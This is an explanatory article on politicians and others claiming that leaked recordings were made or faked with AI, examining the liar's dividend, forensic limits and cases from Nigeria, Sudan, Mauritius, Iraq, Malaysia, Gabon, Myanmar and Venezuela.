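# Claims of AI fakery in political disputes where institutions are weak

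## What a claim of AI fakery is, and when institutions are too weak to settle it

A claim of AI fakery is a public statement that someone used artificial intelligence to make or alter a recording. Politicians make such claims when damaging audio or video of them comes out, often blaming an opponent. Sometimes a laboratory, a court or a newsroom can test the file, and most people will accept the answer. In many disputes, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, nobody can test the file, or one side refuses to believe whoever does.

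A Nigerian case from 2023 shows most of the usual features of these disputes. On 1 April, five weeks after the presidential election, the online newspaper Peoples Gazette published what it presented as a phone call between Peter Obi, who had come third, and Bishop David Oyedepo, the founder of a Nigerian church. A voice like Obi's asks the bishop to speak to Christian voters and says, "This is a religious war." Obi's side gave conflicting answers. *Obi's camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation*, a report from The ICIR, a Nigerian centre for investigative journalism, records that one spokesman defended the call as a private conversation, another spokesperson described it as doctored, and the campaign's media office blamed the ruling party, the APC, for a deep fake. Obi himself said that the audio was fake and that his lawyers would act against the newspaper, according to Prime Business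 Africa's *How Deepfake Audio-visuals Were Used To Shape Political Narratives* (2023). The ICIR's reporter cited a check with Deepware, a detector (software that estimates how likely it is that AI produced a file). The check found no sign of alteration, but the reporter added that the software's effectiveness was in question. An anonymous Twitter account used other software and declared the call fake. People were still arguing about whether the call was real on 22 April, when Prime Business Africa reviewed the affair.

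### Deepfakes, voice clones and leaked calls

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. To make one, a user gives the software recordings of the person talking and a new script to speak in that voice. Politicians are easy targets because hours of their speeches and interviews are public.

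The disputed item is usually a phone call or a voice note (a short spoken message sent through an app such as WhatsApp). Audio deepfakes are cheaper and easier to make than video and contain fewer contextual clues to check, as the Ukrainian fact-checker Olga Yurkova pointed out in a guide from GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network. A phone call has no lips, shadows or visible background to examine, and listeners expect the line to be bad. In 2023 an anonymous TikTok account posted dozens of voice clones of Sudan's deposed president, Omar al-Bashir, as "leaked recordings". The BBC's *Voice cloning tech emerges in Sudan civil war* (2023) exposed the campaign. Radar Africa's *TikTok campaign uses AI to impersonate Sudan's ex-president* describes how the account often presented the clones as meetings or phone conversations, with the graininess of a poor telephone connection.

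A leaked call also has no public original. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, describe a photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, that was doctored to show her tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Fact-checkers could expose the forgery quickly, partly because the real picture was already in wide circulation. The only earlier copy of a leaked call normally belongs to whoever recorded it, and that person tends to have strong reasons to stay hidden. The public gets a copy of a copy. Messaging apps may strip out metadata (information about time and device), and compression can erase traces that an examiner would want, as Dashti (2026) explains in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a study of evidence at the International Criminal Court.

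### Four situations behind the same words

"AI made that" can be a lie, a plain truth or a guess. It helps to keep four situations apart:

- The recording is genuine and the speaker denies it, which makes the claim a false denial. In Sudan in 2023 the politician Mubarak Ardol said that his rivals had used AI to produce a leaked call. Investigators found the recording authentic, according to Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*.
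- The recording is fake and the denial is true. In May 2026 voice notes circulated in which Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, seemed to say that he did not want to end the country's insecurity. Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM's purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026), by a Nigerian fact-checking organisation, concluded that they were deepfakes.
- Someone accuses an opponent of making a fake, which is a fabrication accusation. Before Nigeria's 2023 vote, an aide to the candidate Atiku Abubakar said that opponents had used AI to create a recording in which Atiku and two allies seemed to plan election rigging.
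- Nobody settles whether the recording is genuine. The Obi call was in this state three weeks after its release.

A single recording can involve more than one of these, and the Atiku audio shows why an accusation of fabrication needs its own evidence. The Centre for Democracy and Development, a Nigerian think tank, judged that recording a fake. Its verdict, quoted by Prime Business Africa, describes "an ensemble of various audio files" that someone had edited together, which sounds more like cutting and pasting than voice cloning. If that verdict is correct, the aide was right that the recording was false but may have been wrong about the method. The verdict does not identify a culprit.

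Even when a recording is fake, the wrong person can be accused of making it. After the Tinubu voice notes spread, the president's aide Bayo Onanuga blamed the activist Martins Otse, known as VeryDarkMan, and called for his prosecution. But someone had tampered with one of Otse's videos. Police then arrested a different man as the suspected maker, as The ICIR's *Police arrest suspect behind fake Tinubu AI audio, says Presidency* reports.

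The person who calls a recording fake need not be the person on it. Supporters of Sudan's army ran a campaign claiming that genuine recordings of the rival commander Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, were all made with AI and that he was dead, while Hemedti wanted listeners to believe the recordings. Mohamed also describes cases in which members of the public, without prompting from any politician, reject true material as a deepfake because it does not suit them.

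A false recording may also have been made without AI. Diya reports in *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms*, an opinion article from early 2024, that nearly half of the false and misleading material around Bangladesh's 2024 election involved "cheapfakes", made with ordinary editing tools, while deepfakes accounted for less than 2 per cent. Cloning software has improved since, so the proportions may have changed, but a spliced or mislabelled clip remains a serious possibility in any of these disputes.

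### The liar's dividend

The standard name for what a false denier hopes to gain is the "liar's dividend". The term comes from an article by Chesney and Citron, first posted as a draft in July 2018 and published in the *California Law Review* in 2019. Most of the harms they survey involve people believing in things that never happened, but the liar's dividend involves doubt about real events. They argue that when someone dismisses an authentic recording of their words or actions as a deepfake, the public takes the denial more seriously because it has learned that convincing fakes are possible.

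Nobody has to make a fake for the liar's dividend to exist, a point lost when people shorten the idea to "deepfakes help liars". The dividend comes from awareness of deepfakes, and Chesney and Citron say that it grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger. This complicates proposals for more education, such as Mohamed's recommendation of AI literacy programmes for Sudan. The two positions are compatible only if the lessons teach people how to judge a particular recording as well as how to doubt recordings in general.

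By definition, only the guilty benefit from the liar's dividend. Tinubu's office was telling the truth when it called the voice notes fake, so its denial was not an example. If anything, liars probably make honest victims harder to believe, because honest and dishonest denials use identical words and the public has heard them before. Chesney and Citron treat fabricating counter-evidence, such as an altered video that seems to contradict the accusation, as a separate tactic. They thought this risky for the liar, though less so where nobody else has the technical capacity to expose it.

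Their argument was a prediction illustrated with an imagined case, and experiments are needed to test whether real audiences reward false denials. But a denial can be useful even when it persuades few people. Dashti, writing about trials, uses the term "synthetic doubt" for an objection that a piece of evidence may be an AI product. Such an objection can delay proceedings, force a costly dispute between experts, and give people who benefit from uncertainty something to say in public. An objection made at a press conference can have the same effects.

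### What AI adds to an old excuse

Politicians were calling recordings doctored long before anyone could clone a voice. When secret tapes from the office of Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, became public in 2000, he eventually said that the voice was his but that someone had edited the tapes to distort his meaning. This defence conceded a lot, because an editor can only use words, or at least syllables, that the speaker said at some point. Before machine learning, the main way to build artificial speech was to collect many sound fragments from a speaker and rearrange them, and Chesney and Citron describe detecting doctored audio in that period as fairly straightforward.

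Voice cloning lets people deny a recording without conceding anything. Ardol said that the conversation had never taken place, not that someone had cut it up. He said that the forger had worked from samples of his voice on the internet. Any public figure can say this about any recording, and Dashti thinks this is the change that matters for courts. Judges have always dealt with forged documents and altered photographs, but an objector can now suggest that almost any digital item is a deepfake without pointing to anything wrong with it.

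Cloning also weakens an old safeguard. Investigators protect a file with a chain of custody (a record of who has held it and whether anyone changed it) and a hash (a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does). These can show that nobody has changed the file since investigators collected it, but not that it was authentic when someone first uploaded it. A wholly synthetic file can therefore pass both checks.

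Two denials a few months apart show how little it proves to say that AI can imitate people. Atiku's aide said that in the age of AI "even dead people can be portrayed as delivering speeches". Ardol wrote that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased". Both were right about the technology, but the think tank judged the Nigerian recording a fake, while the Sudanese one was genuine. In *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?*, an opinion article on a run of leaked calls in Zimbabwe, Mbofana (2026) writes that the people implicated blame voice cloning "almost without exception". The article gives no count and tests none of the recordings, so it is evidence that such denials are common, but not of how many were false.

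### Four tests of a judge

When both sides trust someone to examine a disputed recording, a false claim that it is fake should not last long. Institutions are too weak to settle such a dispute when no body has the skill to test the file, is independent of the people involved, is accepted by both sides, and can answer soon enough to matter.

Skill depends on forensic capacity, meaning the people, tools, reference recordings and legal access needed for a proper test. Sudan has very little. African Arguments' *The Deepfake is a powerful weapon in the war in Sudan* names Beam Reports as the only Sudanese fact-checker with international verification. In the same article, Shirin Anlen, a media technologist at the human rights organisation Witness, says that the better detection tools are often out of the public's reach, and that the free ones give results that are hard to interpret and "quite often"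 mark genuine material as fake. Detection is even harder when files are compressed.

When institutions can't settle a claim, amateurs try to, with mixed results. The anonymous account that declared the Obi call a fake relied partly on a video-editing function meant to find cuts between scenes. It then used an AI detection tool, reasoning that AI is "99% reliable". Neither method provides much evidence about whether a phone call is genuine.

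When people distrust even a competent examiner because of who employs them, a verdict carries less weight than facts they can look up for themselves. PRNigeria (2023) reported that digital and forensic investigations had found no evidence of deepfake technology in the Obi call. It also offered evidence that anyone could check without trusting an examiner. The speaker, who sounds like Obi, says he is in Onitsha, and Obi had tweeted on 23 February that he had just arrived there. This fits a genuine call, though a forger could have read the same tweet.

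People may reject a finding even when it is correct. Independent analysts judged the Hemedti recordings authentic with high confidence, but the army's supporters kept calling them AI-generated. Sudan's national television could not credibly settle the dispute, because in March 2024 it had broadcast as real a fake recording of a supposed secret meeting between Hemedti's side and civilian politicians. The recording's creator says he made it as satire and to show how easy such fakes are to produce.

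A denial takes one sentence, but a full examination may require the original file, the device, platform records, specialist software, laboratory work and expert testimony, according to Dashti. An election may be over before the examination is done. On 3 December 2024, a Facebook video advertised a "leaked secret recording" of Ghana's vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, insulting voters. *'Leaked recording' of Ghana Vice President Mahamudu Bawumia making disparaging remarks inauthentic* (Asiedu, 2024) was published on 11 December, four days after Ghana voted and Bawumia lost. Nothing suggests that the clip decided the result, but the correction came too late to help voters.

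These tests apply to individual disputes, so a country can pass them in one and fail them in another, as happened in Nigeria. In 2023 nobody could settle the dispute over the Obi call. The Tinubu voice notes caused much less trouble in 2026, partly because Dubawa could compare them with recent speeches by the president. It also helped that neither the presidency nor the activist it had accused wanted the recording to be real, and both said it was fabricated.

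Even a country with a good reputation may lack a neutral examiner. Channels TV's *Wire tapping scandal rocks Mauritius ahead of vote* (2024) calls Mauritius "a prosperous and stable democracy". Its police joined the prime minister in blaming AI for a series of leaked calls, but they were a party to the dispute. The Guardian Nigeria's *Mauritius reverses ban on social media* reported that one of the voices on the recordings was apparently the police commissioner's.

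## Politicians who say a recording of them was made with AI

A politician who wants to disown a recording can decline to confirm it, say that someone cloned their voice, publish their own comparison, commission an expert report, or complain to the police. Few do all of these, and the order varies.

### The steps of a denial

Silence about a leaked recording makes sense for anyone who does not know what else the leaker has, because the next recording may show that a firm denial was a lie. In autumn 2024 somebody leaked phone calls of Charlotte Pierre, the British High Commissioner in Mauritius. When the matter reached the House of Commons in London, the Mauritian government still had not formally denied the leak, according to Le Mauricien's *Significant Concern du Foreign Office sur les Missie Moustass Leaks*.

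Claiming that someone cloned the voice is a stronger position, but often a vague one. Mubarak Ardol, in Sudan, said plainly that the conversation had never happened. The position of Pravind Jugnauth, the Mauritian prime minister in 2024, is less clear. According to Anganan and Holland's Reuters report, *Mauritius suspends social media until after election, communications regulator says*, he and the police blamed AI manipulation for the leaked calls. In *General Election, 10 November 2024*, a summary by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, he and the police call the recordings AI-generated. Only in the first version do they concede that a real call took place.

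Some politicians publish their own technical objections, as the Indian minister Palanivel Thiaga Rajan did in 2023. Unlike a bare denial, this gives the public something to check. But the politician chooses which genuine recordings to compare with the disputed one, and a speech into a good microphone will sound different from a leaked phone call even when the same person is talking.

An expert report has a similar weakness, because whoever commissions it chooses the expert and can withhold an unfavourable result. Publishing several reports does not necessarily help, since the experts may disagree, as they did over the Honduran leaks of 2025 and 2026.

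Complaining to the police may be the most useful step for a politician whose voice really was faked, because police can obtain phones and telecoms records that journalists can't. A complaint also helps a politician who falsely calls a real recording fake, because it shifts attention from what was said to who leaked it and provides a reason to stop answering questions. In Mauritius, the police commissioner's office announced an investigation after several people complained about the leaks.

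### Mauritius, October 2024

On 18 October 2024, about three weeks before a general election in Mauritius, an anonymous account called Missie Moustass ("Mr Moustache") began posting recordings of private phone calls on social media, mainly on TikTok. It came back under new addresses whenever it was blocked. Its owner claimed to be "a simple civil servant who can no longer stay silent". Within days it had released about 20 conversations involving politicians, police officers, lawyers, journalists and members of civil society, and the total later approached 50.

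Jugnauth and the police blamed AI for the leaked recordings. The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders then contacted the five well-known journalists whose calls had leaked, and all five confirmed that the conversations were real. Nawaz Noorbux, the news director of the private station Radio Plus, recognised a WhatsApp call from August 2022 with a lawyer close to the government. Noorbux had just reported that an adviser to the prime minister had forged an anonymous letter, and the lawyer was trying to find out what more he knew. Noorbux said the authorities were using the AI argument to hide their embarrassment.

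Jugdish Joypaul, another of the five, had good reason to keep quiet because he had left journalism earlier in 2024 to go into politics with Jugnauth's party. He still confirmed the call and demanded an independent inquiry into who had made the recordings. Al Khizr Ramdin, the other person on the call, said that it contained nothing incriminating, so neither man was confirming it to damage an opponent.

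This is strong evidence, but only about the calls these journalists took part in. It shows that AI could not explain all of the leaks, but a leaker with real recordings could still have added a forged one, which the real ones would make more believable.

The clip that caused the most shock involved none of the five. *Mauritius blocks social media amid wire-tapping scandal*, a news-agency story carried by the South African broadcaster eNCA, describes a voice that seemed to be the police commissioner's asking a forensic doctor to alter a report on a man who had died after a beating in police custody. The authorities took the recording seriously enough to reopen the case with a judicial investigation, while the prime minister and the police were telling the public that AI was behind the leaks.

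### The ban, the arrests and the vote

On Friday 1 November the communications regulator ordered internet providers to block all social media until 11 November, the day after the election. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, confirmed that people could not reach Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. Jugnauth's office justified the order by saying the audio might have compromised the security of the republic and its international partners.

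This reasoning fits badly with the claim of AI fakery, because a forged call can cause a diplomatic row but does not give away a secret. The government's other actions also suggested that it was looking for an eavesdropper. According to Human Rights Watch's *Mauritius Ends Social Media Ban ahead of Elections*, it set up a commission of inquiry into "the alleged misuse of telecommunications infrastructure". Cloning a voice does not require access to that infrastructure. On the day of the ban, police arrested Sherry Singh, the former chief executive of Mauritius Telecom, and three other suspects. Police sources gave no details of the charges at the time.

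Both positions could be true if someone intercepted real calls and then altered them with AI. The government could have made that claim by identifying the altered words in particular clips and asking the other people on the calls about them.

The ban lasted about a day. Businesses, civil society groups and opposition politicians objected at once, and many Mauritians turned to VPNs, which can get around a block by routing a connection through another country. Opposition leader Paul Bérenger called the order "a sign of panic". CIVICUS Monitor's *Mauritius* (2025) records that the regulator lifted the ban on 2 November, citing a "consultation with competent authorities".

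Mauritians voted on 10 November, and the opposition Alliance of Change won 60 of the 62 elected seats. Jugnauth conceded quickly. The seat count cannot show how much his denial contributed to the defeat, because voters were also responding to the leaks, the ban and the government's whole record. His claim that the calls were made with AI did not end the controversy, however. According to CIVICUS Monitor, the scandal and the ban overshadowed what should have been his great success of the campaign, a draft agreement with Britain on sovereignty over the Chagos Islands.

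### What investigators and courts have found since

The new prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, told parliament on 4 February 2025 that his predecessor's government had run a mass surveillance system and that he had switched it off. He relied on preliminary findings by the Mauritian police and international cybersecurity experts, according to International IDEA's *Mauritius* (2025). The system could allegedly monitor phone calls, internet traffic and social media across the country, with no judge overseeing it. *In the Shadows of Mass Surveillance*, an editorial in the local weekly Mauritius Times, adds that the system reportedly stored what it collected. That would explain how calls from August 2022 could surface in October 2024.

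Ramgoolam had an obvious interest in these findings because he had campaigned on a promise to make wiretapping a crime. The findings make it much more likely that the leaked calls came from real interceptions, but because they concern equipment, they cannot show that any one clip is authentic.

Police have since built a criminal case around the equipment. In December 2025 they arrested Lilram Deal, the former head of the Counter Terrorism Unit, under the Official Secrets Act. On 20 October 2026 they questioned Jugnauth under caution for almost four hours, putting 37 questions to him about the purchase and installation of listening devices, according to Le Mauricien's *Misie Moustas Leaks — ACQUISITIONS DES APPAREILS D’ÉCOUTE*. The file goes next to the Director of Public Prosecutions, who will decide whether to charge him. Investigators showed him documents that they say bear his signature.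 He did not answer the questions directly, and afterwards complained of political manipulation. (He also faces a money-laundering case, which led to his arrest in February 2025 but is a separate matter.)

Four days after the interview, Le Mauricien's *MISIE MOUSTAS LEAKS* reported that detectives had taken statements from members of the public and shown them intercepted communications. The witnesses recognised the conversations as their own and had not known anyone was listening. No court had authorised the interceptions. The article relies on unnamed sources and does not match these conversations to particular leaked clips, so it is better evidence that eavesdropping took place than that the clips Missie Moustass posted are authentic. Two years earlier, Reporters Without Borders had used the same method of asking the people who were on the line.

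Lawyers for the family of Jacquelin Steve Juliette, who died in custody, asked for a second post-mortem because of the leaked clip, and a French medical examiner, Pierre Perich, carried it out. His report found no "foul play", according to Ground News' *Judicial investigation into the death of Jacquelin Steve Juliette* (2025), an aggregator's summary of local reporting. If the summary is accurate, the finding weakens the suspicion the clip raised about the death, but it does not show whether the commissioner made the call. A police chief might pressure a doctor without knowing what a second examination would find, and a forger might fake such a call about a death already in the news.

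The recordings have also been tested to some extent in court, in a case about a car accident. In September 2022 a car driven by the politician Adrien Duval hit another vehicle and seriously injured its driver. Duval has pleaded not guilty to four charges, which include driving over the alcohol limit and refusing to give samples. In some of the leaked clips, senior officials seem to discuss how to fabricate a case against him, influence the victim's testimony and pressure hospital staff. His lawyers asked the court to halt the trial permanently, arguing that the police had abused the process, and on 16 January 2026 the court watched excerpts from the recordings.

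*‘Moustass Leaks’ and the Law* (Lex, 2026), a legal column in the Mauritius Times, sets out what Mauritian judges require of a recording, following the 1996 judgment *The State v. Bacha*. Whoever relies on the recording must prove that it is original and unaltered, and an expert or someone who knows the voices must reliably identify them. The accused must be able to challenge the evidence, which is difficult when its source is anonymous and cannot testify. Duval's team had difficulty from the start because the man who had transcribed the clips admitted that he could not certify where they came from or identify the voices.

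On 13 August 2026 the magistrate, Pamela Veerabadran-Mudaliar, refused to halt the trial and set the main hearing for early November. allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* (2026), a report from the newspaper L'Express, explains that the defence witnesses had not established where the recordings came from, whether they were authentic or who was speaking. Members of parliament had discussed the affair, but public questions could not substitute for proof. The magistrate did not find that the recordings were fake.

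This ruling therefore does not support Jugnauth's 2024 claim. Nobody had to prove or even allege the use of AI for the recordings to fail as evidence. The burden of proof was on the person using them, and an anonymous leak comes with no chain of custody. This rule benefits officials whose voices seem to be on such a clip, whether they are innocent or guilty.

Two years later, the denial has proved false for the journalists' calls and is no longer credible as an explanation for the leaks as a whole. It is still undecided whether the police commissioner's clip and the recordings in the Duval case are authentic. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory test of any of them.

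### Zimbabwe: many denials, few details

Few of the people whose calls leaked in Mauritius denied what was on them, according to an interviewer's question in Mauritius Times' *Legal Insights on the “Missié Moustass” Controversy*, although some said that AI had fabricated the recordings. But in Zimbabwe, according to Mbofana, nearly everyone caught on a recording blames cloning.

The difference probably has something to do with who was recorded. The Mauritian leaks included calls by journalists, lawyers and diplomats, many of whom had said nothing shameful and had good reason to complain about the eavesdropping. To do so, they had to admit that the calls were real. The Zimbabwean recordings Mbofana describes are of prominent people who seem to incriminate themselves in questionable deals or embarrass themselves in private. He says leakers' motives include exposing wrongdoing, settling scores,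 and extorting money by threatening to release something worse. A person being extorted has a motive to deny the recording whether or not it is real.

Mbofana names none of these people, so readers cannot tell from his column what any of them said, whether a laboratory tested the file, or what consequences the denial had. Every Zimbabwean case he has in mind must therefore count as undecided. He treats the denials as an example of the liar's dividend but offers no evidence that the recordings are genuine.

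Mbofana proposes that anyone who brings a recording to court should have to prove where it came from and that nobody has tampered with it. Mauritius already has a similar rule. In the Duval case, it worked against a defendant who was trying to expose alleged police misconduct, the sort of wrongdoing Mbofana wants leaks to be able to reveal. His claim that no voice clone can be a seamless imitation is also too confident, because a poor phone line and compression can hide small errors.

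### Iraq, 2022: the recordings attributed to Nouri al-Maliki

In July 2022 the Iraqi journalist Ali Fadhil, who lives in the United States, released a series of recordings that he attributed to Nouri al-Maliki, Iraq's prime minister from 2006 to 2014. The speaker insulted Muqtada al-Sadr, a cleric and al-Maliki's great rival in Shia politics, and talked about armed groups preparing for a conflict. Al-Maliki denied that the recordings were genuine and blamed technology that can fake a voice.

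An investigative court in Baghdad opened an inquiry but has published no finding that settles whose voice is on the recordings, and the case remains undecided. Al-Sadr did not wait for a finding before treating the words as al-Maliki's and calling on him to leave politics.

The recordings of al-Maliki leaked while the parties were still negotiating over a new government after the 2021 election. Before the end of July his alliance of Shia parties, the Coordination Framework, chose Mohammed Shia al-Sudani as its candidate for prime minister. The recordings may have cost al-Maliki the nomination, but he already had many opponents, and al-Sadr would have fought his return anyway. Al-Maliki remained one of the alliance's leaders, and in January 2026 it nominated him for prime minister.

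### Malaysia, 2019: the video said to show Azmin Ali

In the Malaysian case, the recording was a video, and an official body tested it. In June 2019, clips of two men in bed together spread through WhatsApp. Haziq Abdullah Abdul Aziz, a ministerial aide, publicly said that he was one of the men and that the other was Azmin Ali, the minister of economic affairs. Sex between men is a crime in Malaysia, so the accusation could have led to prosecution as well as damage to Azmin's reputation.

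Azmin denied it and called the video a plot to destroy him. The suggestion that technology had been used to fake the video came mostly from other people. The prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, said that he did not believe the video and that clever people could now produce all kinds of pictures. Commentators around the world discussed the video as a possible deepfake.

In July the national police chief, Abdul Hamid Bador, announced that CyberSecurity Malaysia, a government agency, had found the video authentic but could not identify the men in it by facial recognition. If the agency was right, the video was not a deepfake, but Azmin could still have been telling the truth when he denied being in it. Whether he was in it remains undecided. In January 2020 the attorney general said he would not charge anyone.

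The affair deepened the feud inside Azmin's party, but he kept his cabinet post throughout. He broke with the party in early 2020, in the upheaval that brought the government down, and became a senior minister in the next one.

### When a denial worked

None of these denials succeeded by convincing an independent examiner that AI had made the recording. Azmin and al-Maliki kept their positions because the people who could have removed them chose not to. Azmin had the prime minister's backing, and al-Maliki led a bloc that his allies needed. It was enough for both men that nobody could prove who was on the recordings, because their allies could then keep working with them without having to defend the contents.

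Jugnauth had no such protection, because voters decided his fate within weeks. He had also denied too much. He blamed AI for a whole series of calls rather than a single recording, so everyone on those calls could contradict him, and five journalists did so within days. The ban then drew even more attention to the leaks. He might have done better to dispute only the most damaging clip, the police commissioner's, which no outside witness or laboratory has authenticated.

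A denial seems to work best when there is a single recording from an anonymous source, no witness is willing to speak, and the audience would rather not know the truth. This reading is reasonable, but it is based on three cases that differ in many other ways, and a fourth could contradict it.

These cases reached the international press because people disputed them, so they cannot show how often politicians lie about AI or how often they get away with it. They leave out politicians who admit a recording is real and resign the same day, as well as those whose true denials everyone accepts at once. A recording that newsrooms drop because its subject threatens to sue may leave no public trace. Mbofana's account of Zimbabwe has the same limitation, because he describes the leaks that became scandals.

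## Politicians who accuse others of making fakes

A politician who accuses someone of faking a recording is claiming both that it is fake and that this person made it, whereas a denial involves only the first claim. A laboratory may be able to show that a voice is synthetic, but finding out who made the recording usually means tracing the file back through phones, accounts and payments. That takes time, and often only the police can do it.

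Politicians rarely wait for evidence that a recording is fake before accusing someone of making it, because the accusation helps them immediately. It turns the person on the recording from a suspect into a victim, and journalists start asking who would fake it. It also gives the police a crime to investigate, and the obvious first person to question is whoever posted the file.

People without power make these accusations too. In Gabon and Myanmar, government critics accused the government of faking a video. They were probably wrong both times, though they had good reasons to distrust the people who released the videos.

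### Gabon: the president's New Year address

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, went abroad for medical treatment in October 2018 and did not appear in public for months. Some people said he was dead. In December the vice-president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke but was in good shape, and the government released a few photographs and a silent video. It then broadcast his usual New Year address, hoping to end the speculation.

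The address made things worse. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in the two previous elections, called it a deepfake. His reasons, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), were that Bongo's face and eyes seemed "immobile" and that his eyes moved out of time with his jaw. Other critics pointed out that Bongo blinked only about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average.

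These observations were accurate, but a stroke can stiffen a face and change the way a person talks. Marc Ona Essangui, a prominent activist, thought a stroke explained everything odd about the video. He suspected the government of hiding an illness that might make Bongo unfit to serve, but he still believed the man on screen was Bongo. His opinion carries more weight than a government supporter's would, because a proven fake would have helped his cause.

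Experts could not give a firm verdict at first. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist then at Dartmouth College, compared the address with other videos of Bongo and said, "Something doesn't look right." Deeptrace, an Amsterdam deepfake-detection company, did not think it was a deepfake. Six months later, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) wrote in Deeptrace's report *The State of Deepfakes* that forensic analysis had found no signs of manipulation and that Bongo had since appeared in public. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes how he looked in the video to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery. Failing to find editing does not prove that a video is genuine, but here it fits with everything else known about Bongo's health, so the accusation was almost certainly false.

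On 7 January 2019, a week after the broadcast, soldiers announced a "national restoration council" on state radio. The government put down the coup within hours. The soldiers' leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said that the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, according to *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) by the German international broadcaster DW. A genuine video of a man recovering from a stroke would raise the same doubts, so his statement doesn't show that a deepfake rumour set off the coup. People often say that it did, and MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) comes close to that account.

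The deepfake theory may even have helped Bongo. If he became unfit to govern, the constitution required the president of the Senate to take over and the country to hold an election within 60 days, so the question that mattered was his fitness, which was hard for the government to answer. Claims that he was dead or that his image was synthetic were much easier to rebut, because he only had to show himself.

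Meanwhile, the authorities made it risky to ask about Bongo's health. *Gabon*, by the digital rights organisation Internet Without Borders, records that they censored local news sites that had raised the subject. One of these, Gabon Review, had asked in January whether the address was a deepfake. In September 2019 the government threatened the news agency Bloomberg with legal action for reporting that Bongo was in hospital in Britain. Some of his opponents abroad made use of the uncertainty. An episode of the American programme Radiolab (Adler 2019) follows a group of them as they taunt him with tweets and videos. Bongo stayed in office until the army removed him in August 2023.

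### Myanmar: a confession on army television

On 23 March 2021, seven weeks after Myanmar's army seized power, military-run television showed a statement by Phyo Min Thein, the detained chief minister of the Yangon region. He said he had gone alone to the house of Aung San Suu Kyi, the civilian leader the army had overthrown, and given her silk, food, US dollars and gold bars.

Viewers noticed that the minister's lips did not match the words, and some people who knew him did not recognise the voice. The historian Thant Myint-U, who had met him dozens of times, thought it did not sound like him at all, according to KrASIA's *Did Myanmar’s military deepfake a minister’s corruption confession?*. Others ran the video through Deepware, the detector that a reporter later used on the Obi call in Nigeria, and widely shared the result, a 90 per cent chance that the video was a deepfake. The technology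 magazine Tech Monitor gives Deepware's score as 98 per cent and adds that software from another company, Sensity, did not class the video as a deepfake.

Sam Gregory, of Witness, thought the army had forced Phyo Min Thein to say the words rather than inserting them digitally. He argued in Coconuts' *Is this guy for real?* that compression could explain the visual flaws. A prisoner reading from a teleprompter in a bare room would also sound different from how he does in a television interview. Gregory was less certain about the voice, which he said needed more analysis, and allowed that the broadcaster might have used a low-quality picture to hide editing.

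Phyo Min Thein testified against Suu Kyi in person, which strengthened the case that the video was real but coerced. Myanmar Now, an independent news outlet, quoted her lawyer as saying that the witness kept his head down, did not look at her and had to be told to speak louder. If the army could get him to make the accusation in court, it had little need to forge a video of him making it. A later MediaCommons essay, *Deepfakes claims, deepfake detection and the forensic mindset*, says that the video was a forced confession and that the online detectors were wrong.

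None of this shows that he bribed anyone. Even a genuine recording of a prisoner's confession is poor evidence that the confession is true, because his captors control what he says. This was always the stronger objection, and it did not depend on any software. In April 2022 a closed court convicted Suu Kyi of taking the bribes and sentenced her to five years in prison, DW reported.

The people who tested the video had nobody to tell them when their tool's results could be trusted. Witness (2021) proposed a standing group of forensic specialists to whom journalists could send disputed recordings of great public interest. It also reported that focus groups of journalists, fact-checkers and activists from Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa worried about who would act as the go-between. A country's biggest media house may have the skills but also ties to the government or powerful businesses.

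### Governments and footage of killings

Gregory also warned viewers in Myanmar that if they assumed everything was fake, the army would soon say the same about citizens' videos of its abuses. He had heard activists in Brazil worry that footage of a police officer killing a civilian would no longer be enough to start an investigation.

Governments do accuse others of making fakes, though the alleged fakes don't always show violence. In October 2021, on the eve of local elections, Georgia's former president, Mikheil Saakashvili, posted videos announcing that he had returned from exile. Senior figures in the ruling party called the videos deepfakes. The police arrested him in Tbilisi the same day.

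On 2 September 2025 the United States destroyed a speedboat in the southern Caribbean. President Donald Trump posted a video of the explosion and said that the strike had killed eleven members of the Tren de Aragua gang. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said in a post printed by the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian that the video was made with AI, and accused the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, of passing it to Trump as proof. His evidence was an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini that the video was most likely AI-made because the explosion looked like a "simplified, almost cartoonish animation". Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, told state television that the video appeared to be AI-generated.

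A general chatbot is a weak test of whether a video is fake. This video was low in resolution, and a distant explosion filmed from the air can look simplified even in genuine footage. Reuters checked the video with software that looks for visual manipulation and found no clear evidence of alteration, but had not finished its analysis, according to an account collected by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts.

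Reporters on the ground provided better evidence. The Venezuelan news site El Pitazo spoke to relatives and neighbours in San Juan de Unare, a coastal community in Sucre state, who confirmed that eleven men had died when the boat was destroyed on its way to Trinidad. Their families posted names and photographs. The accusation of fakery was false, and the government soon abandoned it. About nine days after the strike, Cabello complained on state television that the Americans had killed eleven people, none of whom belonged to the gang. This was a far more serious charge against Washington, and the talk of AI had only made it harder to press.

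Fighters of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the Sudanese paramilitary group that Hemedti commands, captured the city of El Fasher on 26 October 2025, and videos of them killing unarmed people soon spread. The RSF's political alliance, TASIS, said that many of the videos were "fabricated by the media of the Islamic movement", by mercenaries and by others, according to DW's *Sudan* (2025). The accusation did not mention AI or explain how the videos had been fabricated.

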